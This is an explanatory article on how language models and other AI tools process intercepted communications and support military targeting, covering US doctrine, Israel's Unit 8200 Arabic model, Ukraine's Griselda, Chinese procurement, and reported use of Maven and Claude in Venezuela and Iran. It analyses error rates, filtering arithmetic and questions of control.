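# Military use of AI for signals intelligence, and who controls AI in combat

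## Signals intelligence, targeting and the parties involved

Signals intelligence (SIGINT) is intelligence gathered from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, such as radar. Armed forces use it to locate enemies, learn their intentions and, often, choose targets. US forces now also use large language models (LLMs) to process this intelligence. LLMs are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can read, translate, summarise and write. A few private companies make these models, and some restrict by contract how customers may use them.

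In early 2026 one such restriction led to a public dispute. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the developer Anthropic wanted the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) to promise not to use its model Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input, or to spy on Americans. The department refused and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain procurements on security grounds.

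Much of what the models do in operations is secret. Military doctrine and court filings are public, but accounts of particular strikes rest largely on anonymous officials and so deserve less confidence.

### Signals intelligence and the shortage of people to read it

SIGINT has two main branches. Communications intelligence (COMINT) comes from messages such as phone calls, radio traffic, texts and email. Electronic intelligence (ELINT) comes from signals that carry no message, mainly those from radars. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* defines ELINT as covering both operational questions (where a radar is, how it moves, which weapon it serves) and technical ones (the characteristics of its signal, its weak points). The official US breakdown includes a third, smaller branch for signals such as telemetry from foreign weapons. It appears in *What is Intelligence?*,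 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence organisations.

Communications intelligence is the branch of signals intelligence most relevant to language models. Electronic intelligence (ELINT) is largely measurement, and software can match a radar pulse against a library of known emitters. Interpreting a phone call requires someone who knows the language, the dialect and preferably the speakers.

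In the United States, signals intelligence is the job of the National Security Agency (NSA), which may collect only against foreign targets. The NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* describes signals that keep growing in volume, speed and variety, often in foreign languages and often protected by codes. Machines have let the agency collect more, but understanding the material has depended on people who take years to train. The gap between collection and understanding is old. According to internal articles from 2004, which The Intercept later published from Edward Snowden's leak, the NSA had more than 2,300 language missions worldwide, and 85% of them needed a linguist at level 3 or better, meaning one who can follow argument, opinion and outbursts "between the lines". Eavesdropping is harder than ordinary listening because the text may be garbled or incomplete and nobody supplies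 the context.

Meyer (2004), the agency's senior language authority, wrote in *Now You're Speaking My Language* that half of the missions lacked qualified linguists. Service members made up four-fifths of the language workforce, but only 25% of them met the level-3 standard, compared with 51% of the civilians. Overall, about three in ten linguists were qualified for most of the work. The military's own language school devoted over 98% of its teaching to the basic course, which ends at level 2.

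Those figures are more than twenty years old, but the complaint has come back regularly. The Washington Times (2009) quoted a Senate intelligence committee report that blamed shortages in some languages for lost intelligence and for difficulty using what the agencies did collect. Zeoli's (2025) ODNI slides, *Addressing the Shortfall in Foreign Language Education to Meet National Security*, still listed unfilled language posts and difficulty in getting security clearances, while enrolment in college language courses had fallen 16.6% between 2016 and 2021. Zeoli credited AI with helping to sort foreign-language material, but the same slide lists bias in LLMs, overconfidence in AI, and language tools that work less well on classified networks. The number of intercepts that go unread today is presumably classified.

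Intercepted signals go through several steps before they reach a commander, and the U.S. Air Force distinguishes two of them. In processing and exploitation, specialists turn raw collection into usable information, for example by transcribing and translating a call. In analysis and production, analysts judge how reliable the source is and compare the result with the other intelligence they have. But time-sensitive information, including targeting information, is supposed to go out immediately after processing, so a mistranslation can reach the people planning a strike before an all-source analyst has looked at it.

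### From an intercept to a strike

The targeting cycle is the series of steps for finding a possible target, checking it, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. The US version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases, some of which can overlap. For example, suppose an enemy stores attack drones in a disused flour mill at the edge of a town and launches them at a port.

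In the first phase, the joint force commander sets the objective (protect the port) and the priorities among targets, and decides who may validate and approve them.

Intercepts usually enter during target development, the second phase. For example, someone on a monitored phone mentions a delivery to "the mill". A linguist translates the call, an analyst matches it to satellite pictures of lorries, and the staff open an electronic target folder. If they fear they have misread what the building is for, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because that would overload the agencies. The agencies' answer does not limit the commander's authority to strike. A board or similar body must validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules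 of engagement, with advice from military lawyers. Hospitals, schools and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list. Once validated, the mill can be considered for the draft list of prioritised targets.

In the third phase, specialists work out which weapon would be effective and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The doctrine does not allow them to settle this "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

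The central human decision comes in the fourth phase, when the commander approves, rejects or changes the target list. The commander should also weigh the signals intelligence that a strike would sacrifice, since destroying the mill would end interception of its phones.

In the fifth phase, a unit plans and flies the mission, but it must first confirm that the mill still matches the description in the folder. In the sixth, analysts assess the damage, and intercepts help again if survivors talk about what they lost.

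This deliberate process takes time. If a lorry drives out of the mill with drones aboard, the staff switch to dynamic targeting, which has six faster steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A phone signal or an image may reveal the lorry. Sensors fix its position and track it. Validation, the legal check and the approval to strike all fall within the "target" step, perhaps minutes before the weapon is released. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for a much shorter approval process.

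Software can contribute to each of these phases without making any of the decisions. A decision support system gives analysis, rankings or recommendations to the person who decides. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Public evidence suggests that militaries have so far used language models mostly for decision support.

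### Language models and older military AI

An LLM is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds it text, has it predict the next fragment of a word, and adjusts the weights to make the right fragment more likely. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The resulting model is general enough to translate the call about the mill, summarize two hundred reports on the town, and draft an entry for the target folder. If engineers connect it to other software, it can also search databases. The wider term "foundation model" also covers systems that handle images and sound.

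Earlier military machine learning systems were narrower. An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled, and returns a label from a fixed list with a score, such as "tank, 0.8". Other systems use a person's phone records, contacts and movements to score how closely they resemble known members of an armed group.

One advantage of this narrowness was that testers could count the mistakes. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 the image algorithms of Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. Those rates are poor, but a commander who knows them can allow for them. No single figure can capture the reliability of a language model's summaries in the same way, because a summary can be right in every sentence and still omit the one remark that mattered. The Brennan Center also argues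 that officers are more likely to accept a language model's errors because they are written in fluent prose. However, a language model can cite the intercepts behind its answer, which a bare score does not, and a linguist who has the time can then check them.

The Maven Smart System, a platform built by the contractor Palantir, combines intelligence feeds and supports planning and targeting. It uses image recognition and, at least until the 2026 dispute, used Claude alongside it.

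### The parties, and the way onto a classified network

The developer trains the model. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with four developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An integrator, such as Palantir, builds the developer's model into the software that officers use. A cloud host owns and runs the computers. One company can be both host and developer, as Google is.

"The military user" covers many organisations. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), US defence intelligence alone includes the intelligence arms of the services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, and four agencies: the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and maps) and the National Reconnaissance Office (spy satellites). So the organisation that intercepts a call and the command that bombs the target may be separate customers with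 separate contracts.

Congress funds the military's use of AI and can legislate on it, though the Brennan Center judges that Congress has done very little. Its two intelligence committees oversee the NSA, as do the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and several bodies inside the executive branch. Disputes between the government and its suppliers go to other federal courts, where Anthropic has sued over its designation.

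Secret material stays on classified networks, which have no ordinary connection to the internet. US forces use SIPRNet for information classified up to secret and JWICS for top secret intelligence. Analysts on these networks cannot open a chatbot's website, so they need a copy of the model installed on the network itself. Typically a cloud host installs it in a data centre that the government has cleared for secret work, and security officials examine the installation before they authorise its use. The integrator then connects the model to the databases and sets who may see what. Analysts use the integrator's interface and may never deal with the developer. Arrangements differ between contracts, and the public knows few of them in detail.

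As of March 2026, Claude was the only large model operating on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, although OpenAI had by then announced its own agreement.

### Three kinds of control

People who argue over who controls military AI often mean different things by "control". Technical control over the model is the ability to change how it behaves, see what it is doing, or switch it off. Developers have much of this control because they train the model, but whoever runs the installed copy has some too. Contractual control over use rests on a usage policy, the contract terms that state what the developer's model may not be used for. These terms bind people but don't change what the model can do, so they have little effect unless somebody notices a breach and can act on it, by suing or by ending supply. Command over force is the authority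 to order, approve or forbid a strike, which the law gives to military commanders and their civilian superiors.

A source who knew the system told CBS News that Claude was mainly used to sift intelligence reports in the 2026 war with Iran, and that people still ran the targeting process. Anthropic's policy for government customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and required humans to make any decision on a military target. This gave the company a contractual say over how officers reached a decision, but not over which building they hit. An officer who read Claude's summary and approved a strike on the wrong target would still have complied with the requirement.

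The Pentagon was in nearly the opposite position. It had complete command over the strikes in Iran but did not own Claude, the Anthropic model it was using. In March 2026 it ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within six months, and CBS News reported that it kept using them in Iran in the meantime. The Brennan Center points out that such private ownership limits what the military can see and change in its own software. Better contract terms would not have changed that. Without usage restrictions, officers could have asked Claude for anything the law allowed, but its answers would still have depended on how Anthropic had trained it.

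## How language models process intercepted communications

Claude reportedly sifted intelligence reports during the war with Iran. Before an intercepted phone call can appear in such a report, someone has to find the speech in the signal, transcribe it, translate it, recognize that it matters and work out who was talking about what. Software can now do part of each of these jobs. But each step relies on the output of the previous one, usually without the original sound, so an early mistake tends to look like an ordinary fact later on.

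Smaller, specialised models for speech and translation do much of the early processing. LLMs matter more from the search stage onward, although a single large model can now handle several steps at once.

### From a signal to a translated text

The process begins with radio engineering. Savage's *Ukraine conflict* describes Eter, a Ukrainian system on the front line whose three direction finders detect communication signals, drones and electronic warfare equipment. Bearings from several antennas give a transmitter's position, which is useful even if nobody understands what is being said. If the signal carries speech, software separates the voices from the static, cuts the recording into utterances and identifies the language. This replaces an operator who listens on headphones for someone to talk. If the software misses a faint voice, there is no transcript, and nobody later in the process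 has a reason to look for one. The software can also mistake static for a voice, and the next program may then turn the static into words.

The next program is a speech recogniser, which replaces the person who types out the call. (Text messages skip both steps.) The recogniser cuts the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the energy at each pitch, and predicts the most probable sequence of words, based partly on the sound and partly on which words usually follow one another. These word patterns help with everyday sentences but can cause errors in names, call signs and map references, because the recogniser may replace an unfamiliar word with a common one that sounds similar.

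Engineers usually measure the result by its word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number the speakers said. The formula gives every word the same weight. TechUkraine (2022), which republished a WIRED article, quotes a Russian soldier passing on a warning about artillery fire on a highway, with an instruction not to travel in a column. In Russian, the "not" is one short syllable. If a recogniser dropped only that word from a 200-word conversation, its word error rate would be 0.5%, but the transcript would contain the opposite instruction.

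Police radio is probably the closest civilian equivalent that researchers can study openly. For *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) assembled about 62,000 hand-transcribed transmissions, totalling about 46 hours of audio, or under three seconds each. They tested off-the-shelf speech recognisers, recognisers they had trained further on police radio, and models they had built for the purpose. They found that both machines and people had difficulty transcribing the audio. The human difficulty affects how far one can trust any accuracy figure in this field, because testers score a recogniser against a human transcript. Where the transcriber was guessing, the score partly measures whether the machine made the same guess.

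A noisy room can make even clear speech hard to transcribe. The Russian speech recogniser *Pisets* (2026) took part in a mass public dictation in April 2024. It had to transcribe a philologist reading clearly and loudly to a 200-person classroom, using the classroom's microphone. Coughing, rustling paper, conversation and echo all hindered it.

Neither result applies directly to intercepts. The police officers and the philologist wanted their listeners to understand them, while people who expect eavesdroppers may speak obscurely or switch languages within a sentence. Jamming can also remove part of the signal. But an intelligence agency may have years of recordings from the same network, linguists who know the speakers, and the chance to train a recogniser on those recordings. The recogniser's error rates could be lower or higher than the civilian ones, and agencies have good reason to keep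 them secret.

Replacing a linguist with translation software removes a check that was part of the linguist's work. In the flour mill example, someone on the call mentions a delivery to "the mill", which might be the name of a café or a family's nickname for a house. A linguist would probably note the ambiguity, but a translation program usually returns one fluent sentence, so a reader who doesn't know the language cannot tell that the meaning was uncertain.

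Coded speech is harder still, because even an accurate translation may not reveal what the speakers mean. Russian troops in Ukraine have talked on the radio about "carrots" and "tea bags". *Detecting Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes how Ukrainian soldiers near Kreminna worked out what such talk meant by listening in shifts around the clock and comparing what they heard with reconnaissance drone images and detailed maps of enemy positions. A model could learn such a code if it had enough examples with known outcomes, but the speakers can change it overnight.

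### Search, and the arithmetic of rare messages

Once the calls are text, somebody has to find the ones worth reading. The older method is a list of keywords. Soldiers in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, tagged phrases for such searches, according to the London Review of Books. Search by meaning works differently. A model turns each message into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its developers have trained it so that messages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software does the same with the analyst's query and ranks the messages by how closely the vectors point in the same direction:

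similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the vector of the query and m that of a message, and a value near 1 means a close match. A search for "weapons delivery" can now find "he's bringing the rifles tonight", which contains neither word. The method is weak when a message's apparent topic doesn't reveal its meaning. "The rifles are coming" and "the rifles aren't coming" may get similar vectors because they are about the same thing, while "bring the carrots", where "carrots" is code for rifles, is grouped with messages about groceries. The analyst sees only the top-ranked messages, and may then report that a network has not discussed weapons when most of its messages are about them.

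An agency can also have a model score every incoming message and flag the ones that seem to matter. When few messages matter, most flags can be wrong even if the model's error rates are low. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 messages matter, and the model flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 messages that matter and 9,999 that don't, so only about 0.94% of its flags would be correct.

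A second model can check the flagged messages. If it keeps 95% of the relevant ones and wrongly keeps 10% of the others, about 90 relevant messages and about 1,000 irrelevant ones remain. This raises the share of correct flags to about 8%.

This 8% assumes that the two models' errors are independent, so that the second model is no more likely to wrongly flag a message if the first one did. Often it will be more likely, because both models may work from the same faulty transcript, or share a developer and much of their training data. If a teenager says that his brother will kill him for scratching the car, both models may flag the message because it contains the word "kill". Suppose the second model, which wrongly keeps 10% of ordinary messages, keeps half of those the first wrongly flagged. Then about 5,000 false flags survive and the share of correct ones is under 2%. If it keeps all of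 them, the second pass removes no false flags and loses five more of the messages that mattered.

| Stage | Messages that matter | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first filter | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After a second pass with independent errors | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| After a second pass that keeps half the false flags | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| After a second pass that keeps all the false flags | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

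The value of these results depends on how the flagged messages are used. If linguists read them at two minutes each, even the first filter cuts the work from more than 33,000 hours for the full million messages to about 336 hours for the 10,094 it flags. But if someone treats the flags as a list of suspects, more than 99 in every 100 entries are there by mistake.

The kind of traffic makes an even bigger difference. On a radio network that only enemy soldiers use, perhaps one transmission in five matters. Of 1,000 such transmissions, the same filter would catch 190 of the 200 important ones and wrongly flag 8 of the other 800, so about 96% of its flags would be right. A filter that works well on a battlefield network can therefore fail badly on a whole population's phone calls.

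Nobody sees the five relevant messages that the first filter drops, and they are unlikely to be a random five. A disproportionate share will probably come from people who use code words or a rare dialect, and some of those people will be the ones the agency most wants to find.

### From names to a finished report

Next, software extracts the names, places, phone numbers and dates from each message and connects them in a graph, which replaces the analyst's card index. Each dot is a person or place, and each line is a call, a meeting or a family tie. The typical errors are merging two people who share a name and splitting one person whose name is spelled several ways. Merging is more dangerous because it can attach one man's address to the record of another man who deals in weapons, so that every search for the dealer returns the wrong house. A line on the graph also looks the same whether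 it is based on ten clear calls or one bad recording.

An LLM can then summarise the calls, in place of an analyst's notes. It may leave out the remark that mattered or invent something (hallucination). More subtly, it may drop a speaker's doubt, turning "He might be at the mill, I think" into "he is at the mill", and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that the speaker was unsure. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, cites researchers from China's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities, who judged in June 2024 that LLMs' hallucinations were then too serious for the models to be used directly in open-source intelligence. The researchers were presenting a specialised version of Meta's Llama model, so they had some interest in finding general models inadequate.

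To measure how often a language model invents details when summarizing intercepts, an agency would need linguists, who are in short supply, to check a sample of summaries against the audio and mark each statement as supported, contradicted or absent. Civilian tests on news articles or business meetings would be a poor substitute, because their source text is clean and a summary that faithfully repeated the errors in a bad transcript would still score well.

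When the model drafts a report from several summaries, it may count the same information twice. Two summaries of the same call, or a call and a later message that repeats it, can look like two sources that agree. Human analysts make this mistake too, but they have often seen where the material came from.

The newest way to search intercepted messages is to ask questions about them. The software finds the messages that best match the question and passes them to an LLM, which writes an answer. In +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, says an officer could ask whether two people had ever met and get an immediate answer from data scattered across many sources. Goshen also warns that such answers often make no sense. Plausible answers are probably a greater worry. For example,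 "no record of a meeting" may mean that the two never met, that nobody intercepted the call, or that the speech recogniser misspelled a name.

A software agent is an LLM that runs a series of searches by itself, using each result to choose the next. It can do in minutes what takes an analyst a day. But if the first search returns the wrong man, the agent can go on to collect a lot of true information about him.

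Small errors add up over a chain of processing steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six steps preserves the meaning of a message 95% of the time and that the errors are independent. Then only about 74% of messages (0.95 to the sixth power) come through intact. A later model may improve that figure by using context to repair an obvious mishearing. But the repair is a guess, and it removes the nonsense word that would have shown a human reader that there was an error.

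### Israel's model of spoken Arabic

The fullest public account of a language model trained on intercepts concerns Unit 8200. Davies and Abraham (2025), *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, described the model in March 2025 in a joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Three anonymous Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. Unusually for this subject, a named intelligence officer had also described it publicly. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the project's lead, said in a 2024 lecture in Tel Aviv that the team had tried to gather all the Arabic data the Israeli state had ever had.

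Dialect was the main reason to build the model. According to Sayedoff, existing models could process the standard Arabic of newspapers and official speech but not what people say on the phone. OpenAI had also refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit use it on its offline system, though the army later bought OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud. The internet held too little spoken Arabic to train on, because people do not post transcripts of their phone calls, but Unit 8200 had millions of conversations. A security source told +972 Magazine that a call in which someone says he is waiting outside the school has no intelligence value but is "gold" for training. The project advanced after October 2023, when reservists from technology companies joined the unit. Goshen confirmed that some of his employees took part. The Jerusalem Post reported that the training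 covered Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic.

One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, partly from surveillance, but no second source has confirmed that figure. Speaking that many words at 150 words a minute would take about 11 million hours, and no team could transcribe that much speech by hand. Any part of the collection that came from phone calls was probably transcribed by speech recognition software. If so, the model learned its dialect partly from that software's mistakes, and an agency that used the model to check the software's transcripts would not be checking them independently.

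Accounts differ slightly on how far the model had progressed. The Guardian's article, which the Irish Examiner republished as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, describes a tool that the unit has built. +972 Magazine wrote that the model was still in training in the second half of 2024 and that it was unclear whether the army had deployed it. Neither account establishes that the model has contributed to an arrest or a strike.

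The army's smaller language models sort intercepted material, transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it for keywords, according to the same investigation. Commanders in the West Bank can read the translated intercepts without knowing Arabic or going through Unit 8200's language centres. One source described a model that looks for words that indicate "troublemaking", and said that the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. These uses screen a whole population, so most flags from even a good filter will be wrong.

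How the flags are used matters more here than how accurate the models are. Several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, a renewable six-month term without charge or trial. One source said that a division commander sometimes wanted 100 arrests a month in his area. Under such a rule, a mistaken flag can put someone in prison for six months without anyone ever discovering the mistake. These accounts come from anonymous sources, though several of them agree about the detentions. The army declined to answer specific questions and said that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure its intelligence is accurate. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services over its storage of intercepted calls (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025).

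### Russian radio traffic in Ukraine

Ukraine mainly listens to enemy soldiers, so a much larger share of what it intercepts should be worth reading. Early in the full-scale war, Primer, a US company that sells AI tools to intelligence analysts, ran Russian military radio through nearly the whole chain. Its engineers adapted existing tools to collect recordings from web feeds, clean up the noise, transcribe and translate the speech, and pick out key information. Primer argued that analysts who listen to every minute may deliver their findings hours late. This was a demonstration by the seller, using publicly available recordings. The Ukrainian army still typically relied on people in a room to translate messages and interpret commands, according to The Lowdown Blog (2022), which republished the same WIRED article.

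Later the army adopted a Ukrainian system, Griselda. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by a Washington think tank, describes how Griselda extracts useful reports from group chats in which Ukrainian soldiers post thousands of messages a day. It also processes intercepted Russian audio, which would otherwise need something like a large call centre. Griselda transcribes the conversations, identifies the people and places in them, and builds a graph of the links. The results go to Delta, the army's digital map of the battlefield. Griselda shows that this work can be automated, but CSIS describes the method as natural language processing, a broader category than LLMs, so it is unclear how much of the work an LLM does.

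Griselda's performance figures come from people with a stake in the system. Its founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, estimated that it cuts human labour by 99%. The study attributes this estimate to him in its case study but presents it as a finding in its summary. The estimate also does not measure accuracy. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced that information can be retrieved 28 seconds after it arrives, according to the Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has developed a unique AI-based intelligence gathering system*. In Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence*, he names special operations forces and the security service among the bodies that work with the system's developers. His statement is official evidence of adoption, but it also lacks an error rate.

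Still, the arithmetic of the two filters explains one strength of the Ukrainian arrangement. When Griselda places suspicious activity on the map, a nearby drone operator can fly a drone over to look. The drone's footage does not depend on the radio call, so it can reveal a mistranslation that every program in the chain missed. This works for a vehicle in a field, but less well for a person's intentions or a meeting that took place last week.

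Checks of this kind also guard against deception. *War in Ukraine*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, notes that both sides are fighting an information campaign and advises comparing intercepted transmissions with events on the ground and with other reports. If a Russian officer lies on the radio because he expects Ukrainians to be listening, even a perfect transcript and translation will contain the lie.

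Ukrainian developers are cautious about leaving the later steps to software. Musiyenko, a developer working on a system that screens social media for signs of Russian troops, told UNITED24 Media that fully autonomous analysis and automated reporting were still far off. He was talking about open sources, where the text is usually cleaner than a radio transcript.

### China's requests, and what is known of the United States and Britain

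Evidence about China comes mostly from procurement documents and patents, which show much more about what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants than about what it has. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. Several cover steps in the chain described above, including speech recognition, live translation of English audio and video, rapid translation of Ukrainian documents, recognition of key leaders' voices, and automatic weekly and monthly reports. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The collection contains no classified requests, which a signals intelligence unit would probably use for its most sensitive orders.

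Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in Chinese military procurement records, mostly from late 2023 onward. Only three were likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work, and all three concerned open sources or foreign science and technology. A patent application filed in late 2024 by a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, does cover signals intelligence. The institute proposed further training ChatGLM, an open Chinese model, on intercepts, imagery, agents' reports and other intelligence. To handle signals, the design includes one model of how communications change over time and another of internet traffic and where it flows. The enhanced LLM would translate, summarise, spot gaps and draft reports at every stage of intelligence work. A patent application does not require a working product, and Haver warns that the makers of such tools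 have an incentive to exaggerate.

The idea of merging intercepts with other sources predates the current models. An analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, traces it to PLA guidance on joint operations that entered trial use in 2020. Capable models that the PLA can run itself have since become easier to obtain. Over about six months of 2025, the PLA sought tools built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in dozens of procurement documents, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. In Haver's account, PLA researchers complain that they have too little specialised text for training and that it is difficult to use state secrets for it. Unit 8200 seems to have overcome this obstacle.

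Public statements about US use of language models do not confirm that the models process raw intercepts. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis among Claude's uses at the Department of War and other national security agencies. *US Accused of Using AI For Spying, Killer Robots* (borzou, 2026), a commentary on that statement, infers from the company's installation of its models on classified networks that they have processed foreign communications. This may be true, but it doesn't follow, because a model on a classified network may receive only finished reports. The source who described Claude's work to CBS News spoke of finding patterns in reports and summarising them. The NSA's backlog of foreign speech gives it an obvious motive to use models on intercepts, but that is weak evidence that it has done so.

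There is even less evidence for Britain, where GCHQ handles signals intelligence. +972 Magazine briefly mentions that British intelligence agencies are developing their own LLMs, but does not name the agencies or the material. It also reports that the CIA has built a tool similar to ChatGPT for open-source information. Former American and British security officials told the investigators that Israel takes greater risks than the United States or Britain in using AI for intelligence analysis.

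## AI in planning and targeting: Venezuela and Iran in 2026

Planners have to combine intercepts, satellite images and other reports before a commander can act on them. US forces now do much of this work on the Maven Smart System, which they used in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to news reports, they also used Claude in that war and in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The evidence for Maven's use is much stronger than the evidence for Claude's, and many accounts confuse the two.

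### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The project first worked on drone video, which was accumulating faster than analysts could watch it. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Maven Smart System is one product of the programme and uses others, including software that recognises objects in images. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every US combatant command used the system and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgets.

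The version of Maven at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites the book *Project Maven* by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system's use in Iran at a Palantir conference in March 2026. He said it combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Maven therefore does receive signals intelligence, but Stanley's description doesn't specify whether it arrives as raw intercepts or finished reports.

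Simply putting all the data in one place probably accounts for a good part of the time saved. Analysts used to consult several unconnected systems, and some worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, said his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. His figures are estimates from memory, but Stanley also said that staff had been moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

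In the earlier example of the flour mill, an image-recognition model searches the drone video and draws a yellow box around each lorry it finds. An analyst confirms or corrects each label. The satellite pictures and the intercepted call appear on the same map. When an officer selects the mill as a target, an algorithm lists the aircraft and missiles that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen, and later checks the damage on the same video feeds.

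The Pentagon has shown this ranking of weapons in public demonstrations. Much less is known about how Maven ranks targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the system can suggest targets and help staff set priorities. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) adds that Maven finds them by cross-referencing military databases with open sources, which might include social media posts about enemy movements. Neither article explains how Maven ranks one target above another.

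The language model was a late addition to this system. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer that connects Maven to language models. According to unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, staff can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, build assistants with access to particular databases, and look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that a language model can also look for patterns over time in thousands of image detections. At the mill, the image model would count the lorries each night, and an officer could ask the language model whether the count rises before drone attacks.

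Defense One concludes that Claude was an add-on, because Maven's data fusion and damage assessment existed before any language model did. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps the other modules work together and does not recommend targets. This is plausible, but the distinction between presenting information and recommending targets is hard to maintain in practice. If an officer asks which sites in a district deserve attention and Claude summarises another module's list, the order and wording of its answer can influence the officer's choice.

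Weapons specialists and lawyers keep their places in the targeting cycle, and Pentagon policy requires a human to select every target.

### Claude in the raid on Venezuela

The Washington Post reported that US forces used Claude in the operation that captured Maduro, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. CSIS notes that the reports place Claude in a Palantir system but don't specify which one, so it may not have been Maven.

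Claude's role in the Venezuela raid is unknown. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* credits Claude and Maven with real-time targeting in Venezuela and Iran, but the Post's sentence about real-time targeting, as OODA Loop quotes it, mentions only Iran. Albergotti writes that military AI currently helps mostly with unknown or moving targets, "like in the case of Maduro". Software that reads many reports quickly would suit a search for one man, but Albergotti's remark is about military AI in general and does not show that Claude helped find Maduro. The raid's clearest effect was on the contract dispute, since, according to the Brennan Center, Anthropic asked for its restrictions after the military had reportedly used Claude there.

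### What reporters say Claude did in Iran

The Wall Street Journal reported within days of the first strikes that the military had used Claude in the attack (cited in Fortune, 2026). Claims about its use for particular tasks vary a lot in quality.

Intelligence assessment is the best-supported use of Claude. A source directly familiar with Claude's military capabilities told CBS News that it sifts through reports, and Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Both accounts match the tools described in Palantir's own documents.

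The Washington Post is the main source on target identification and coordinates. Three people familiar with Maven told the paper that the system was helping to provide real-time targeting and to prioritise targets. Two of its sources said that most of the military now used Maven with Claude every day, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. The Decoder also relays claims that the system suggested hundreds of targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. These claims are about Maven with Claude inside it, and they don't show that Claude itself produced any coordinates. It probably had little reason to, because target databases and imagery already supply them. Reporters traced the coordinates in only one case, the strike on a school in Minab, and found that officers had created them from a defence agency's data.

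Later accounts omitted this distinction. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But 1,000 is the number of targets US forces struck, and the Post had credited the whole system with suggesting hundreds.

According to The Decoder, the Guardian also reported that Palantir's system recommends weapons, taking into account stocks and past performance against similar targets, and that it uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The weapon recommendation closely resembles what the Pentagon has demonstrated. The legal evaluation would matter more, because giving the commander legal advice is a lawyer's job. Both claims are about Palantir's system, not specifically Claude.

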